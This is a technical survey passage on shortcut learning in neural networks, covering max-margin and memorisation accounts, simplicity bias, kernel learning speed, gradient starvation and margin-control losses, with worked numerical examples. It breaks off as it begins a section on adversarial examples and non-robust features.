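Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, added noise to a task of this kind. Each input is a list of d numbers:

x = [B × shortcut, label, noise]

The shortcut and the label are each +1 or −1, and the noise is d − 2 independent values drawn afresh from a standard normal distribution for each example. The label itself appears in the input, so a weight of 1 on that entry and 0 elsewhere solves the task perfectly. The factor B makes the shortcut larger in magnitude than the core feature, so a smaller weight on it has the same effect.

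A linear model trained on 1,000 examples with d = 300 and B = 10 reached 100% accuracy in training but under 40% in the test. The shortcut agreed with the label in 90% of the training examples and 10% of the test examples. Test accuracy was still below 50% after 50,000 passes through the data, when the training loss was about a billionth. The model was right on about 90% of the test examples where the shortcut agreed with the label, but on only about 30% of the exceptions. It must have classified the training exceptions by their noise, which does not help with new examples.

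Their Theorem 1 gives conditions under which the max-margin solution behaves like this. Suppose that there are n training examples and that the shortcut disagrees with the label in k of them. There are constants C₁ and C₂ such that, if n is large enough and

- k is less than n/10,
- d is at least C₁ × k × log(3n), and
- B is greater than C₂ × √(d/k),

then, with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), B times the shortcut's weight is greater than the core feature's weight. The shortcut then contributes more to the output than the core feature does. When the two disagree in a new example, the noise is as likely to help as to hurt, so accuracy on new exceptions is at most 50%.

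The proof compares the smallest-norm solution that relies more on the shortcut with the smallest-norm solution that relies at least as much on the core feature. A small weight on the shortcut is enough to classify the majority. To classify the exceptions, the model can multiply each one's noise vector by its label, add up the results and use a small multiple of the sum as its noise weights. Because the sum includes each exception's own noise, it raises that exception's margin by an amount proportional to d, the number of noise dimensions. The noise in any other example is unrelated to the sum, so that example's margin changes by a random amount that grows only as √d. With enough dimensions, the model can therefore memorise the exceptions without misclassifying the majority.

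For example, suppose d = 3,000, B = 10 and 10 of the 1,000 training examples are exceptions. A model that uses only the core feature needs a weight of 1 on it, so its squared norm is 1. A second model has no weight on the core feature, a weight of 0.2 on the shortcut, and noise weights equal to 0.0012 times the sum just described. The shortcut contributes 0.2 × 10 = 2 to the margin of each majority example and −2 to that of each exception. The dot product of an exception's noise vector with itself is about 3,000, so memorisation adds about 0.0012 × 3,000 = 3.6 and brings the exception's margin to about 1.6. The second model's squared norm is 0.04 for the shortcut plus about 0.0012² × 10 × 3,000 = 0.043 for the noise, or about 0.083 in total.

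| | Core feature only | Shortcut and memorised noise |
|---|---|---|
| Squared norm | 1 | about 0.08 |
| Margin on majority training examples | 1 | about 2 |
| Margin on training exceptions | 1 | about 1.6 |
| Margin on new exceptions | 1 | about −2 |

Chance overlaps between noise vectors typically change the margins in the last column by about 0.2, so all the training margins will very probably exceed 1. The second model fits the training data with about a twelfth of the squared norm, but it misclassifies almost every new exception.

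This comparison illustrates the theorem but does not prove it, because a model could combine the core feature with some memorised noise and have a squared norm well below 1. Puli and colleagues therefore had to find a lower bound on the squared norm of every solution in which the core feature contributes at least as much as the shortcut. In this example their bound is about 0.14, so the solution that relies on the shortcut still has a smaller squared norm.

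C₁ is several million in the proof, so neither the experiment nor the calculation above meets the theorem's conditions. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the experiment indicates that the effect is far more common than the theorem guarantees. The effect also occurred in a neural network with a hidden layer of 200 units, which classified all the training examples correctly but under 40% of the test examples.

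A penalty on the squared norm, the usual remedy for overfitting, helped little. On a version of the linear task with 800 dimensions, a very small penalty raised test accuracy to about 50%, and larger penalties made it worse than no penalty. Puli and colleagues suggest that limiting the norm favours the shortcut even more, because the shortcut needs a smaller norm.

### Memorisation and model size

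In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) later isolated the role of the noise, using a similar task in which the shortcut agreed with the label in 90% of the training examples and had five times the scale of the core feature. When the inputs had no noise particular to each example, the model learned the shortcut first, but the exceptions then forced it to shift to the core feature, and it generalised well. With such noise, the model memorised the exceptions, so its training loss fell to zero and no error was left to push it towards the core feature. They also proved a version of this result for linear models. The result fits the two-input example, in which the max-margin solution ignores the shortcut because the input contains nothing to memorise.

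Deep networks show some evidence of the same division of labour. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) found a small set of neurons that strongly affected training accuracy on minority groups but had little effect on majority groups. The networks classified minority examples well in training and poorly in testing.

The idea that networks memorise minority examples predates these studies. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied it in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* by varying model size. An overparameterised model is larger than it needs to be to fit every training example. They trained with a reweighted loss that counts each group equally regardless of its size. On CelebA, the smallest network misclassified 25.6% of the worst group in the test set. Networks large enough to fit the training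 set perfectly misclassified more than 60%, although their average error was lower. On Waterbirds, the lowest worst-group error was 26.6% among small models and 42.4% among models that fitted the training set perfectly. With ordinary ERM, the worst-group error was high at every size.

Their explanation is that a small model cannot memorise the minority examples, so under the reweighted loss it has to find a rule that works for them. A large model can fit every training example, and training favours the perfect fit that requires the least memorisation. In their theory the core feature is noisy, so a model that relies on it has to memorise a fixed fraction of all n examples, while a model that relies on a cleaner shortcut has to memorise only the minority. They proved that the squared norm of the solution grows with n if it relies on the core feature, but only with the number of minority examples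 if it relies on the shortcut.

Simulations supported this account. In a synthetic dataset with 90% majority examples, worst-group error rose from 28.5% for the best small model to about 55% for very large ones. When the researchers replaced the shortcut with uninformative noise, or made the groups equally large, increasing model size no longer raised this error.

The max-margin solution also explains why reweighting did not help the large models. The solution must give every training example a margin of at least 1, however much each example counts in the loss. Removing majority examples leaves fewer that must meet this requirement, so a model can rely on the core feature with smaller weights. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues trained a large network on a balanced subset with 3.4% of the data. Its worst-group error was 15.1%, lower than that of the best small model trained with reweighting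 on all the data.

Puli and colleagues agree that training selects a solution by its norm, that memorising a few exceptions adds little to that norm, and that reweighting leaves the max-margin solution unchanged. They disagree that the core feature must be noisy or the model overparameterised for training to prefer the shortcut. In their main experiment, the core feature predicted the label perfectly and the model had 300 weights for 1,000 examples. Their theorem requires many noise dimensions for each exception, not for each training example, so a model can have enough weights to memorise the exceptions but too few to memorise the whole dataset.

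It is less clear which account fits CelebA better. Puli and colleagues looked at its misclassified photographs and found blond people labelled "not blond" and non-blond people labelled "blond". The labels are therefore noisy even though hair colour is visible, which makes the assumption of a noisy core feature more realistic than it first appears.

### Geometric and statistical skews

Nagarajan and colleagues had already dropped the assumption that the core feature is noisy. They studied only tasks that should be easy, where the core features determine the label and follow the same distribution everywhere. The shortcut in these tasks takes only two values and is independent of the core features given the label. They identified two ways gradient descent can still produce a model that relies on the shortcut.

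*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* describes a geometric skew, which comes from the number of examples that a model has to separate. In image data, the norm of the max-margin solution grows with the training set, possibly because larger datasets contain more unusual examples, though the paper leaves the cause open. Separating only the minority of examples on which the shortcut fails therefore takes a much smaller norm than separating the whole dataset. The model can keep its norm small by classifying the majority with the shortcut and using the core features only as much as the minority requires.

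Let r be the norm needed to classify the minority from the core features, divided by the norm needed to classify all the training examples from them. With B = 1, they proved that the shortcut's weight in the max-margin solution satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ shortcut weight ≤ 1/r − 1

If r = 1, the upper limit is zero and the model does not rely on the shortcut. If r = 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the shortcut then lowers the margin by at least 1.2, so an example with a margin of 1 is misclassified.

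The task with 3,000 dimensions can also be read this way if the noise is counted as a feature that can help separate the examples. Without the shortcut, fitting all 1,000 examples takes a squared norm of at least about 0.25, while fitting the ten exceptions alone takes about 0.003. The two papers describe much the same reduction in norm, although Nagarajan and colleagues do not separate the core feature from the noise. This matters for their conclusion, because a positive weight on the shortcut does not always cause errors. Puli and colleagues give an example of a model that puts some weight on the shortcut and still classifies every test example correctly. Their theorem compares the shortcut with the core feature, so it can establish that accuracy on the exceptions is no better than chance.

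A statistical skew, by contrast, arises because training stops after a finite time. At the start, all examples have about the same loss, so the majority determines the direction of the average update, which increases the shortcut's weight. If the shortcut agrees with the label in a fraction p of the examples, the first update to this weight is proportional to 2p − 1. Later updates could remove the weight, but they shrink as the loss falls.

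The example with two inputs shows how slow this is. Take B = 1, p = 0.9 and the exponential loss e^(−margin), which is easier to analyse than cross-entropy and behaves similarly at large margins. The shortcut's weight settles near ½ ln(0.9/0.1) = 1.10, while the core feature's weight grows with the logarithm of the training time. The shortcut's weight is about 17% of the core feature's after 1,000 units of time, and still about 8% after a million. Such a model classifies every example correctly even if the shortcut reverses. It fails only if the reversed shortcut is also much stronger in the new data, by a factor of about six after 1,000 units.

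To test for this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues built a dataset with a statistical skew but no geometric one. They made two copies of each image, one in which an added shortcut agreed with the label and one in which it did not, then duplicated the agreeing copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates add no new points to separate, so they leave the max-margin solution of a linear model unchanged. Networks trained on the duplicated data still did worse than those trained on the balanced data when the researchers changed the shortcut's strength and its relation to the label. The max-margin account alone does not predict this difference, so it cannot fully explain shortcut learning in networks trained in practice.

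*Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) also analysed a finite stage of training, for a two-layer convolutional network. It proved that if the shortcut is much stronger than a core feature that predicts the label perfectly, and the shortcut agrees with most labels, then at some point in training the network has learned the shortcut while its response to the core feature has barely changed from its random starting value.

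### Losses that favour equal margins

If the preference for the largest margin causes the problem, training with a loss that doesn't create that preference should reduce it. Puli and colleagues propose losses that favour equal margins, an approach they call margin control. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the margin grows, but their losses fall until the margin reaches a chosen value and then rise, so they are lowest when every example has that margin.

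In the linear task, a model whose margins are equal on all training examples cannot use the shortcut. A weight on the shortcut raises the margins of the majority and lowers those of the exceptions. To keep the margins equal, the noise would have to cancel this difference exactly in every example, which random noise cannot do when there are more examples than weights. By their Theorem 2, if d is less than n and every training example has the same positive margin b, then with probability 1 the model has a weight of b on the core feature and 0 on everything else.

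They tested four such losses. Two add a penalty for large outputs to cross-entropy. Spectral decoupling penalises the squared output, and "marg-log" penalises a logarithm of it. The other two change the margin before computing cross-entropy. "σ-damp" shrinks large margins, and "σ-stitch" reverses the loss beyond a threshold. On the linear task, all four raised test accuracy from below 50% to nearly or exactly 100%. With the small neural network, they reached 100%.

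The table gives worst-group accuracy on three standard datasets. Training never used group labels. The left number in each cell is for models whose settings the researchers chose by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. The right number is for models they chose without group labels, by accuracy averaged over the classes.

| Loss | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
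| Cross-entropy (ERM) | 72.8 / 57.5 | 70.8 / 69.1 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4 / 70.3 | 80.5 / 78.7 | 69.9 / 67.8 |
| Marg-log | 82.8 / 74.2 | 78.2 / 77.9 | 68.4 / 66.8 |
| σ-damp | 79.4 / 70.8 | 78.6 / 74.8 | 69.6 / 65.6 |
| σ-stitch | 81.1 / 76.7 | 75.9 / 74.5 | 67.8 / 66.0 |

Every margin-control loss did better than ERM in every column, by about 5 to 19 points, though each figure is an average of only two runs. Without group labels, the four losses also did better on all three datasets than two methods that take more compute and use one model's predictions to guide the training of another.

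These gains are weaker evidence for the theory than the results on the linear task. Theorem 2 requires more examples than weights, but these networks have far more weights than examples, so many solutions could give equal margins. The researchers also trained them with variants of Adam, a popular alternative to plain gradient descent. Soudry and colleagues warned that Adam changes which solution training reaches, although Puli and colleagues cite later proofs that Adam is also biased towards large margins. Spectral decoupling came from a different theory, about how learning one feature slows the learning of others, so its success does not show which explanation is right.

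The training curves offer some further support. ERM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA varied by more than 20 points with the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and with weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. The best ERM model used large values of both, and the researchers stopped its training early. Its loss was about 0.4 on the examples where the shortcut worked and on the exceptions, which suggests these settings had kept the margins small and similar. In a run with a lower learning rate, the exceptions had a higher loss and the worst-group accuracy was about 20 points lower.

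Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) proved in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* that linear networks can rely on a shortcut even when a strong penalty on the outputs is used to control the margin.

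## Why some features are learned before others

Real training usually stops well short of the max-margin solution, so the order in which a network learns its features also matters.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties that affect which features a network uses. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label. Availability is how easily the network can extract and use the feature, regardless of how well it predicts the label. In several experiments, networks preferred a feature to one that predicted the label better, so predictivity alone does not determine which features a network uses.

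### Simplicity bias

Researchers first discussed simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient descent to find simple functions, as a reason why large networks generalise well. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues showed in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) that it can also make networks ignore good features. They defined a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible with that feature alone. If every positive example has a higher value than every negative one, one piece is enough, and they call the feature linear. In a "5-slab" feature, the two labels alternate over five intervals, so the boundary needs four pieces, and a 7-slab feature needs six.

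Shah and colleagues' main synthetic dataset had one linear feature and 49 5-slab features, each of which determined the label on its own. To test which features a trained network used, they replaced a feature's values with values drawn at random from the data, which removes its relation to the label. Randomising the linear feature reduced the network's ranking score from 1.0 to 0.5, the level of chance. Randomising all 49 slab features instead left the score at 1.0 and hardly changed the network's confidence. The result was the same for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. A network with 2,000 hidden units ignored 249 complex features in favour of one linear feature. Without the linear feature, however, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the slabs and reached 100% accuracy.

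They also built an image version, where each picture shows a handwritten digit (0 or 1) above a photograph (a car or a truck). Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs. This preference can be changed. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained networks in successive rounds with a modified gradient descent meant to diversify what they learn. The middle layers of networks from later rounds contained more information about the photographs. However, in a test of image classifiers on changed data, ensembles trained this way did no better than ensembles of ordinary networks.

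In these datasets the ignored features predicted only as well as the preferred one, or slightly worse. Shah and colleagues therefore made the linear feature noisy, so that it gave at most 95% accuracy, and combined it with 7-slab features that still predicted perfectly. The networks still relied only on the linear feature, and their test accuracy was 94% to 95%. Trying many learning rates, batch sizes and other settings did not help. Training accuracy was between 98% and 99.9%, so the networks must have fitted most of the training examples that the linear feature misclassified, but in a way that did not carry over to new examples, as in the memorisation experiments of Puli and colleagues.

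Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with one linear feature, one 3-slab feature and noise. The weights on the linear feature grow to roughly √d times those on the slab feature, where d is the number of input dimensions, and the slab weights barely change from their starting values. The proof covers a number of training steps that does not grow with d, so it does not show what would happen with much longer training.

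*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that networks trained on images of textures show a similar preference, learning from a few low-frequency components (the coarse variations in brightness) even though the many high-frequency components predict the label better.

### Varying availability and predictivity separately

The number of linear pieces is only one factor in how easy a feature is to learn. Hermann and colleagues built datasets in which they could set availability and predictivity independently. Each example has two hidden values, and the sign of each matches the label with a chosen probability. To form the input, they multiplied each value by an amplification factor and a random 100-dimensional direction vector, then added the two resulting vectors. They call the more predictive feature the core feature and the more amplified one the shortcut.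 In every dataset, the sign of the core feature matched the label 90% of the time.

The statistically optimal classifier also makes some use of the shortcut here, because both features are noisy. Hermann and colleagues therefore subtracted the optimal classifier's reliance on the shortcut from the network's, and they call the difference shortcut bias.

When both features predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, networks relied more on the more amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive, for example when it was right 85% of the time and was amplified 64 times as much. Deeper networks were more biased toward the more amplified feature. Linear models had little of this bias, but adding one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

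The finding about linear models seems to conflict with the experiments of Puli and colleagues, in which a linear model failed badly because the shortcut had ten times the scale of the core feature. The results probably differ because their inputs also contained hundreds of noise values, which the model could use to memorise the exceptions to the shortcut. The inputs of Hermann and colleagues contained only the two features, and a linear model can compensate for an amplified feature by giving it a smaller weight. Nonlinearity is therefore sufficient but not necessary for a shortcut bias.

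Hermann and colleagues found the same contrast in a theoretical analysis of very wide networks with one hidden layer. Let a be a feature's amplification and μ its average value for the positive class, in standard deviations. Linear networks are equally sensitive to the amplification of both features. Networks with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, are more sensitive to the feature with the larger a × μ. A feature that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ = 1.04, so ReLU networks favour the second once its amplification is more than about 1.24 times that of the first. The theorem gives the direction of this preference but little indication of its size in practice, because the two sensitivities, defined as derivatives, are equal up to the eighth order and first differ at the ninth.

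In images, size plays a role similar to amplification. A ResNet-18 trained on pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square relied too much on the circle's colour when the circle was larger, even if that colour predicted the label less well than the square's. On Waterbirds, Hermann and colleagues kept the bird 99% predictive of the label and varied how predictive the background was. As the background became more predictive, the network's accuracy on images with mismatched birds and backgrounds fell much faster than an optimal classifier's would. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or removing the background's colour each raised accuracy on these images, which is good evidence that these properties affect the background's availability.

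### How the kernel determines learning speed

The neural tangent kernel helps explain why a network learns some features sooner. It is a table with one entry for each pair of training examples, and the entry is large if a training step on one example strongly changes the output for the other. Formally, the entry is the dot product of two gradients:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

where ∇f(x) lists how much the output for x changes with each weight. In an extremely wide network each weight moves very little during training, so K stays almost constant.

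Let e be the list of errors on the training set, each one the label minus the output. With squared loss and small steps at learning rate η, gradient descent changes the errors at the rate

de/dt = −η K e

So an error on one example is also reduced by steps on other examples, in proportion to their entries in K. Some patterns of error across the training set, the eigenvectors of K, keep their shape under this process and only shrink. If λᵢ is the eigenvalue of pattern i, meaning the number by which K multiplies it, then

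error along direction i at time t = e^(−ηλᵢt) × error along direction i at the start

where the e on the right is the constant 2.718. The speed differences can be large. When a direction has 5% of its error left, e^(−ηλt) is 0.05. A direction with a tenth of the eigenvalue then has 0.05^0.1, or 74%, of its error left, and it needs ten times as long to get down to 5%.

For example, suppose a linear model has two inputs, one that equals the label and a shortcut that equals +3 or −3 and agrees with the label in sign 90% of the time. The kernel then has two nonzero eigenvalues, one about 29 times as large as the other. The direction with the larger eigenvalue, which the model learns faster, consists mostly of the shortcut. The table shows how much each feature contributes to the output over time. One unit of time is how long the faster direction takes to reach 5% error. All outputs are multiplied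 by the label, so the target is 1 and a negative output is a mistake.

| Time | Contribution of the shortcut where it agrees | Contribution of the core feature | Output on the majority | Output on the exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.82 | −0.50 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| 30 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

At first the model misclassifies every exception, but by the end of training it has almost stopped using the shortcut. A difference in learning speed therefore causes lasting reliance on the shortcut only if training stops early or something else hinders learning of the core feature.

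### Gradient starvation

Cross-entropy loss can slow the learning of other features once a network has learned a shortcut. An example's contribution to each update is proportional to 1/(1 + e^margin), which is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.0067 at a margin of 5. Once the shortcut gives the majority examples a margin of 5, they contribute about a seventy-fifth as much to learning any other feature as they did at a margin of 0. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for cases where learning frequent features reduces the gradient available for learning rarer ones.

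Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave the term a precise definition. They treat a feature as a direction of the same kind as in the kernel analysis, with a strength s that corresponds to its eigenvalue. Let z₂ be the trained network's response to feature 2. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger reduces that response:

dz₂ / d(s₁²) < 0

They proved that this happens in very wide networks trained with cross-entropy and a small weight penalty, if the two features have unequal strengths and occur together in some examples but not all.

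Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate this with two classes of points that form interlocking crescents. When no straight line could separate the classes, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After they shifted the points slightly so that a line could just separate the classes, the network used almost only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary passed very close to the data. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

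Pezeshki and colleagues developed spectral decoupling from this theory. It is the penalty on squared outputs that Puli and colleagues later tested as a form of margin control. It keeps the response to the strong feature small, so the majority examples keep supplying gradient for the other features. Pezeshki and colleagues tested it on Colored MNIST, where the task is to tell low digits from high ones. The digit's colour agreed with the label in 80% or 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. A quarter of the labels were wrong, which limited accuracy to 75%. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ERM and 68.4% with spectral decoupling, compared with 73.0% for ERM on images without colour.

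The new penalty did not stop the network from learning colour. On images with colour but no digit, the ERM network and the penalised network both scored 9.4%, as expected if they relied on a colour that usually indicated the wrong label. But the ERM network was almost completely confident in its predictions from colour, while the penalised network was less confident, so the digit's shape could override the colour. Pezeshki and colleagues chose the settings using the test environment, so the result shows that the penalty can change which feature determines the prediction, but not that a developer without such data would find the right settings.

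In "Gradient Starvation", spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 40.4% to 83.2%. Puli and colleagues later found a much smaller gain, largely because their ERM model was better tuned. Accuracy with spectral decoupling was similar in both papers.

### Preferences that remain after convergence

Lim and colleagues studied how the composition of a dataset affects both the speed of learning and the final model. They assumed that the data form clusters, most of which share the shortcut, as in Waterbirds. For a linear network, suppose that the cluster centres are at right angles to one another. If cluster k contains a share πₖ of the data and its centre is at distance mₖ from zero, and σ² is the average variance within clusters, then the eigenvalue of the direction towards its centre is

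λₖ = σ² + πₖmₖ²

Shortcuts get large eigenvalues because most examples share the same shortcut, so a step on one example also reduces the error on many others. After training with squared loss, the model's weight on direction k has size πₖmₖ / λₖ. The table applies these formulas to two clusters at distance 1 that contain 90% and 10% of the data.

| Variance within clusters | Eigenvalues, large / small cluster | Final weights, large / small cluster |
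|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.91 / 0.11 | 0.99 / 0.91 |
| 1 | 1.90 / 1.10 | 0.47 / 0.09 |

In each row, the larger cluster has the larger eigenvalue and the larger final weight, but its advantage in final weight shrinks as its advantage in eigenvalue grows. When the clusters are tight, the model learns the large one about eight times as fast as the small one but ends up weighting both almost equally. When they are spread out, it learns the large one less than twice as fast but gives it five times the weight. Variance affects the final weights because a weight on a noisy direction adds error to every prediction, and for a rare cluster the benefit is too small to justify a large weight. Lim and colleagues argue that analyses that assume very small variance, including that of Hermann and colleagues, miss this effect.

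It also explains why controlling the margin does not always remove the preference. Lim and colleagues proved that as the penalty in spectral decoupling grows, the decision boundary of a linear network approaches the one that squared loss would give. If squared loss favours the large clusters, a linear network with a strong penalty will favour them too. Puli and colleagues proved that equal margins remove the shortcut, but in their task the label was one of the inputs, so a linear model could give every example exactly the same margin. When the clusters are spread out, no linear model can do this, and the best compromise favours the majority.

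*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) examines how regularisation affects the final model. Each input has a core part and a shortcut part, and the output depends only on the core part and noise. To measure reliance on the shortcut, Bombari and Mondelli replace the core part of an input with an unrelated one and compute how strongly the prediction still varies with the original output.

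Linear regression without regularisation, trained on more examples than input variables, learns on average not to rely on the shortcut. A ridge penalty, which grows with the squared weights, creates this reliance because moving some weight from the core part to a correlated shortcut can reduce the penalty. Bombari and Mondelli also proved that, with enough examples per input variable, the penalty strength with the lowest test loss on the training distribution lies in a range where reliance on the shortcut is positive and increases with the penalty strength. A developer who tunes the penalty on an ordinary test set will therefore choose a model that uses the shortcut.

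Their bound on this reliance grows with the largest eigenvalue of the shortcut's covariance matrix, which is large if the shortcut varies mostly along one direction. They use this eigenvalue as a measure of simplicity. In photographs of boats and trucks, they made the background less simple by spreading its variation more evenly over many directions, and the model relied on it less.

Overparameterisation has an effect similar to the ridge penalty. Bombari and Mondelli analysed a random features model, which is a two-layer network that trains only its second layer. If it has far more hidden units than training examples, its predictions match those of linear regression with a ridge penalty of

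(2d/n) × (ν/κ) + (2d/(κp)) × r

Here d is the size of each part of the input, n the number of examples, p the number of hidden units and r the explicit penalty. The numbers κ and ν measure the linear and nonlinear parts of the hidden units' activation function. The first term remains when r is zero, so the large network behaves as if it were penalised even without an explicit penalty. In the simulations, the implicit penalty was about 0.05 with tanh, a common activation function, and the model relied on the shortcut. With an almost linear activation, the penalty was about 0.005 and reliance was close to zero. This may partly explain why Hermann and colleagues found a bias only after adding nonlinear units, although they trained both layers of their networks.

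### A shortcut against XOR, from start to finish

The kernel analyses assume that the network's internal features barely change during training, but practical networks learn new ones. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a case without that assumption. Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are equal, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). Neither number alone helps predict the label, so no linear model can learn the rule. The third number is the shortcut, which matches the label in all but a minority fraction m of examples. The remaining numbers are noise.

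The model is a two-layer ReLU network. Each hidden unit has a weight on every input and one output weight, and training changes both. Every step uses fresh examples, so the network cannot memorise the exceptions.

Phase Ia is very short. A hidden unit moves the output towards the shortcut's value only if its weight on the shortcut has the same sign as its output weight. The starting weights are random, so the signs differ in about half of the units. In those units, training moves the shortcut weight through zero so that the signs match.

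In phase Ib, the shortcut weights grow exponentially. The XOR weights also grow in proportion to their size, but their initial push is smaller by a factor of about √d. At the end of this phase, the network follows the shortcut on almost every input, so it classifies the majority correctly and the minority incorrectly, with margins of about the same size and opposite sign.

Phase II takes up most of the training. As the majority margins grow, the majority examples supply less gradient, so the shortcut weights grow more slowly. The XOR weights almost stop growing, partly because of this loss of gradient, as in gradient starvation. They also stall because a ReLU unit can learn XOR only from inputs where the first two numbers affect whether the unit is on. Once the shortcut weight is much larger than the others, the shortcut alone determines this for nearly every input.

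The theorem states that, with high probability, after about as many steps as the same kind of network needs to learn XOR without a shortcut,

majority accuracy ≥ 1 − d^(−C) and minority accuracy ≤ d^(−C)

for a large constant C. As d grows, the first tends to 1 and the second to 0. Besides conditions on the network's width, starting weights, learning rate and batch size, the proof requires m to shrink faster than 1/log d. The exceptions must therefore become rarer as the dimension increases. Only phase II needs this condition, to ensure that the shortcut weights never start to shrink. Since the result is about a limit, it does not determine what happens in a particular dataset with, say, 5% exceptions.

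If m stays constant, the exceptions eventually stop the shortcut weights from growing. The network gets these examples confidently wrong, so their gradients remain large while those of the majority fade. In simulations with d = 100, the XOR weights stayed small when 10% of the examples were exceptions. When exceptions made up a large enough share, the shortcut weights rose and then fell, and several hidden units with small shortcut weights began to learn XOR at around step 500. Other units kept relying on the shortcut, so the network never fully dropped it.

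LaBonte and Muthukumar support this with a calculation for a single idealised hidden unit. The XOR weight catches up with the shortcut weight after a time of about

ln(√g / w₀) / (2m(1 − m)g), where g = ln((1 − m)/m)

and w₀ is the XOR weight at the start of the calculation. For w₀ = 0.01, this is about 11 units of time if 20% of the examples are exceptions, 35 if 2% are, and 220 if 0.2% are. A proof for the whole network is still missing.

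The simulations agree with the experiments of Bayat and colleagues, in which networks moved from the shortcut to the core feature unless they could memorise the exceptions to the shortcut. Networks can often memorise them in ordinary training on a fixed dataset.

### Can "simple" be defined without looking at what networks learn?

The claim that networks prefer simple features explains something only if "simple" is defined independently of what networks prefer. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that the field lacked a general definition of a feature, which is why earlier demonstrations used partly artificial datasets. Shah and colleagues, for example, could count linear pieces in their synthetic data, but they had no such count for their images and relied on the intuition that digits are simpler than photographs.

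Researchers can compute variance before training. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) finds that colour accounts for more of the variance in Colored MNIST than the digits do, and that networks readily learn such high-variance features early in training.

However, variance and the number of linear pieces each explain cases that the other doesn't. Multiplying a feature by 64 leaves the number of linear pieces unchanged, but Hermann and colleagues found that it can reverse a network's preference. In the XOR data, every input has the same variance and no two inputs are correlated, so variance gives no reason to expect the network to learn the shortcut first.

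The neural tangent kernel can account for both scale and shape, but it depends on the network as well as the data. Lim and colleagues use it to measure the availability of a labelling, which they define as how closely the labelling aligns with the directions that have the largest eigenvalues. Using a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and CelebA, they found higher availability for shortcut labels than for the true labels. This test is partly circular, because they chose the shortcut labels by inspecting the trained network's predictions. In a cleaner experiment with digits, they added a patch to the corner of each image as the shortcut, and its availability increased as they enlarged it from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels.

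Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, define simplicity by description length, and use it to predict when a network will switch features. Suppose that describing a model which uses a certain feature takes L bits, and that encoding each label with its help takes D bits. For N training examples the total is L + N × D, and the theory predicts that the network will use the feature with the smallest total. A shortcut with a small L wins on small datasets. A core feature that predicts better wins once

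N > (L of core − L of shortcut) / (D of shortcut − D of core)

For instance, if the core feature takes 10,000 more bits to describe but saves half a bit per label, the switch comes at 20,000 examples.

Nobody can compute the shortest possible description of a model, so Marty and colleagues estimate L from the excess loss a network accumulates on new examples before it learns the feature. By this measure, a feature is simple if a network can learn it from few examples, so the definition still depends on the network. They avoid circularity by measuring each feature in a separate dataset, where it alone predicts the label, and then using those measurements to predict what networks will do when several features compete.

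They tested this on images of coloured digits with watermarks. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across their experiments. As predicted, networks trained on more data switched from using colour to using the digit's shape. But some watermarks revealed which environment an image came from, which made them highly predictive of its label, though hard to learn. On large enough datasets, the networks used these watermarks instead of the digit's shape.

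## Non-robust features and adversarial examples

Neural networks rely on patterns that people cannot see, as well as on ones that people can see once they know to look, such as the background of a photograph or the negation in a sentence. Much of the evidence for this comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs changed very slightly to make a network misclassify them. For example, a network can confidently classify an altered photograph of a dog as an aeroplane even though the photograph looks unchanged to a person.

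Many researchers treated errors on adversarial examples as flaws in the network, caused for instance by overfitting. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that these errors can also come from features that predict the label well on ordinary data. If so, ERM favours these features because they lower the training loss, and an attacker can cause errors just by altering them.

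### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if it is correlated with the label:

E[y × f(x)] ≥ ρ

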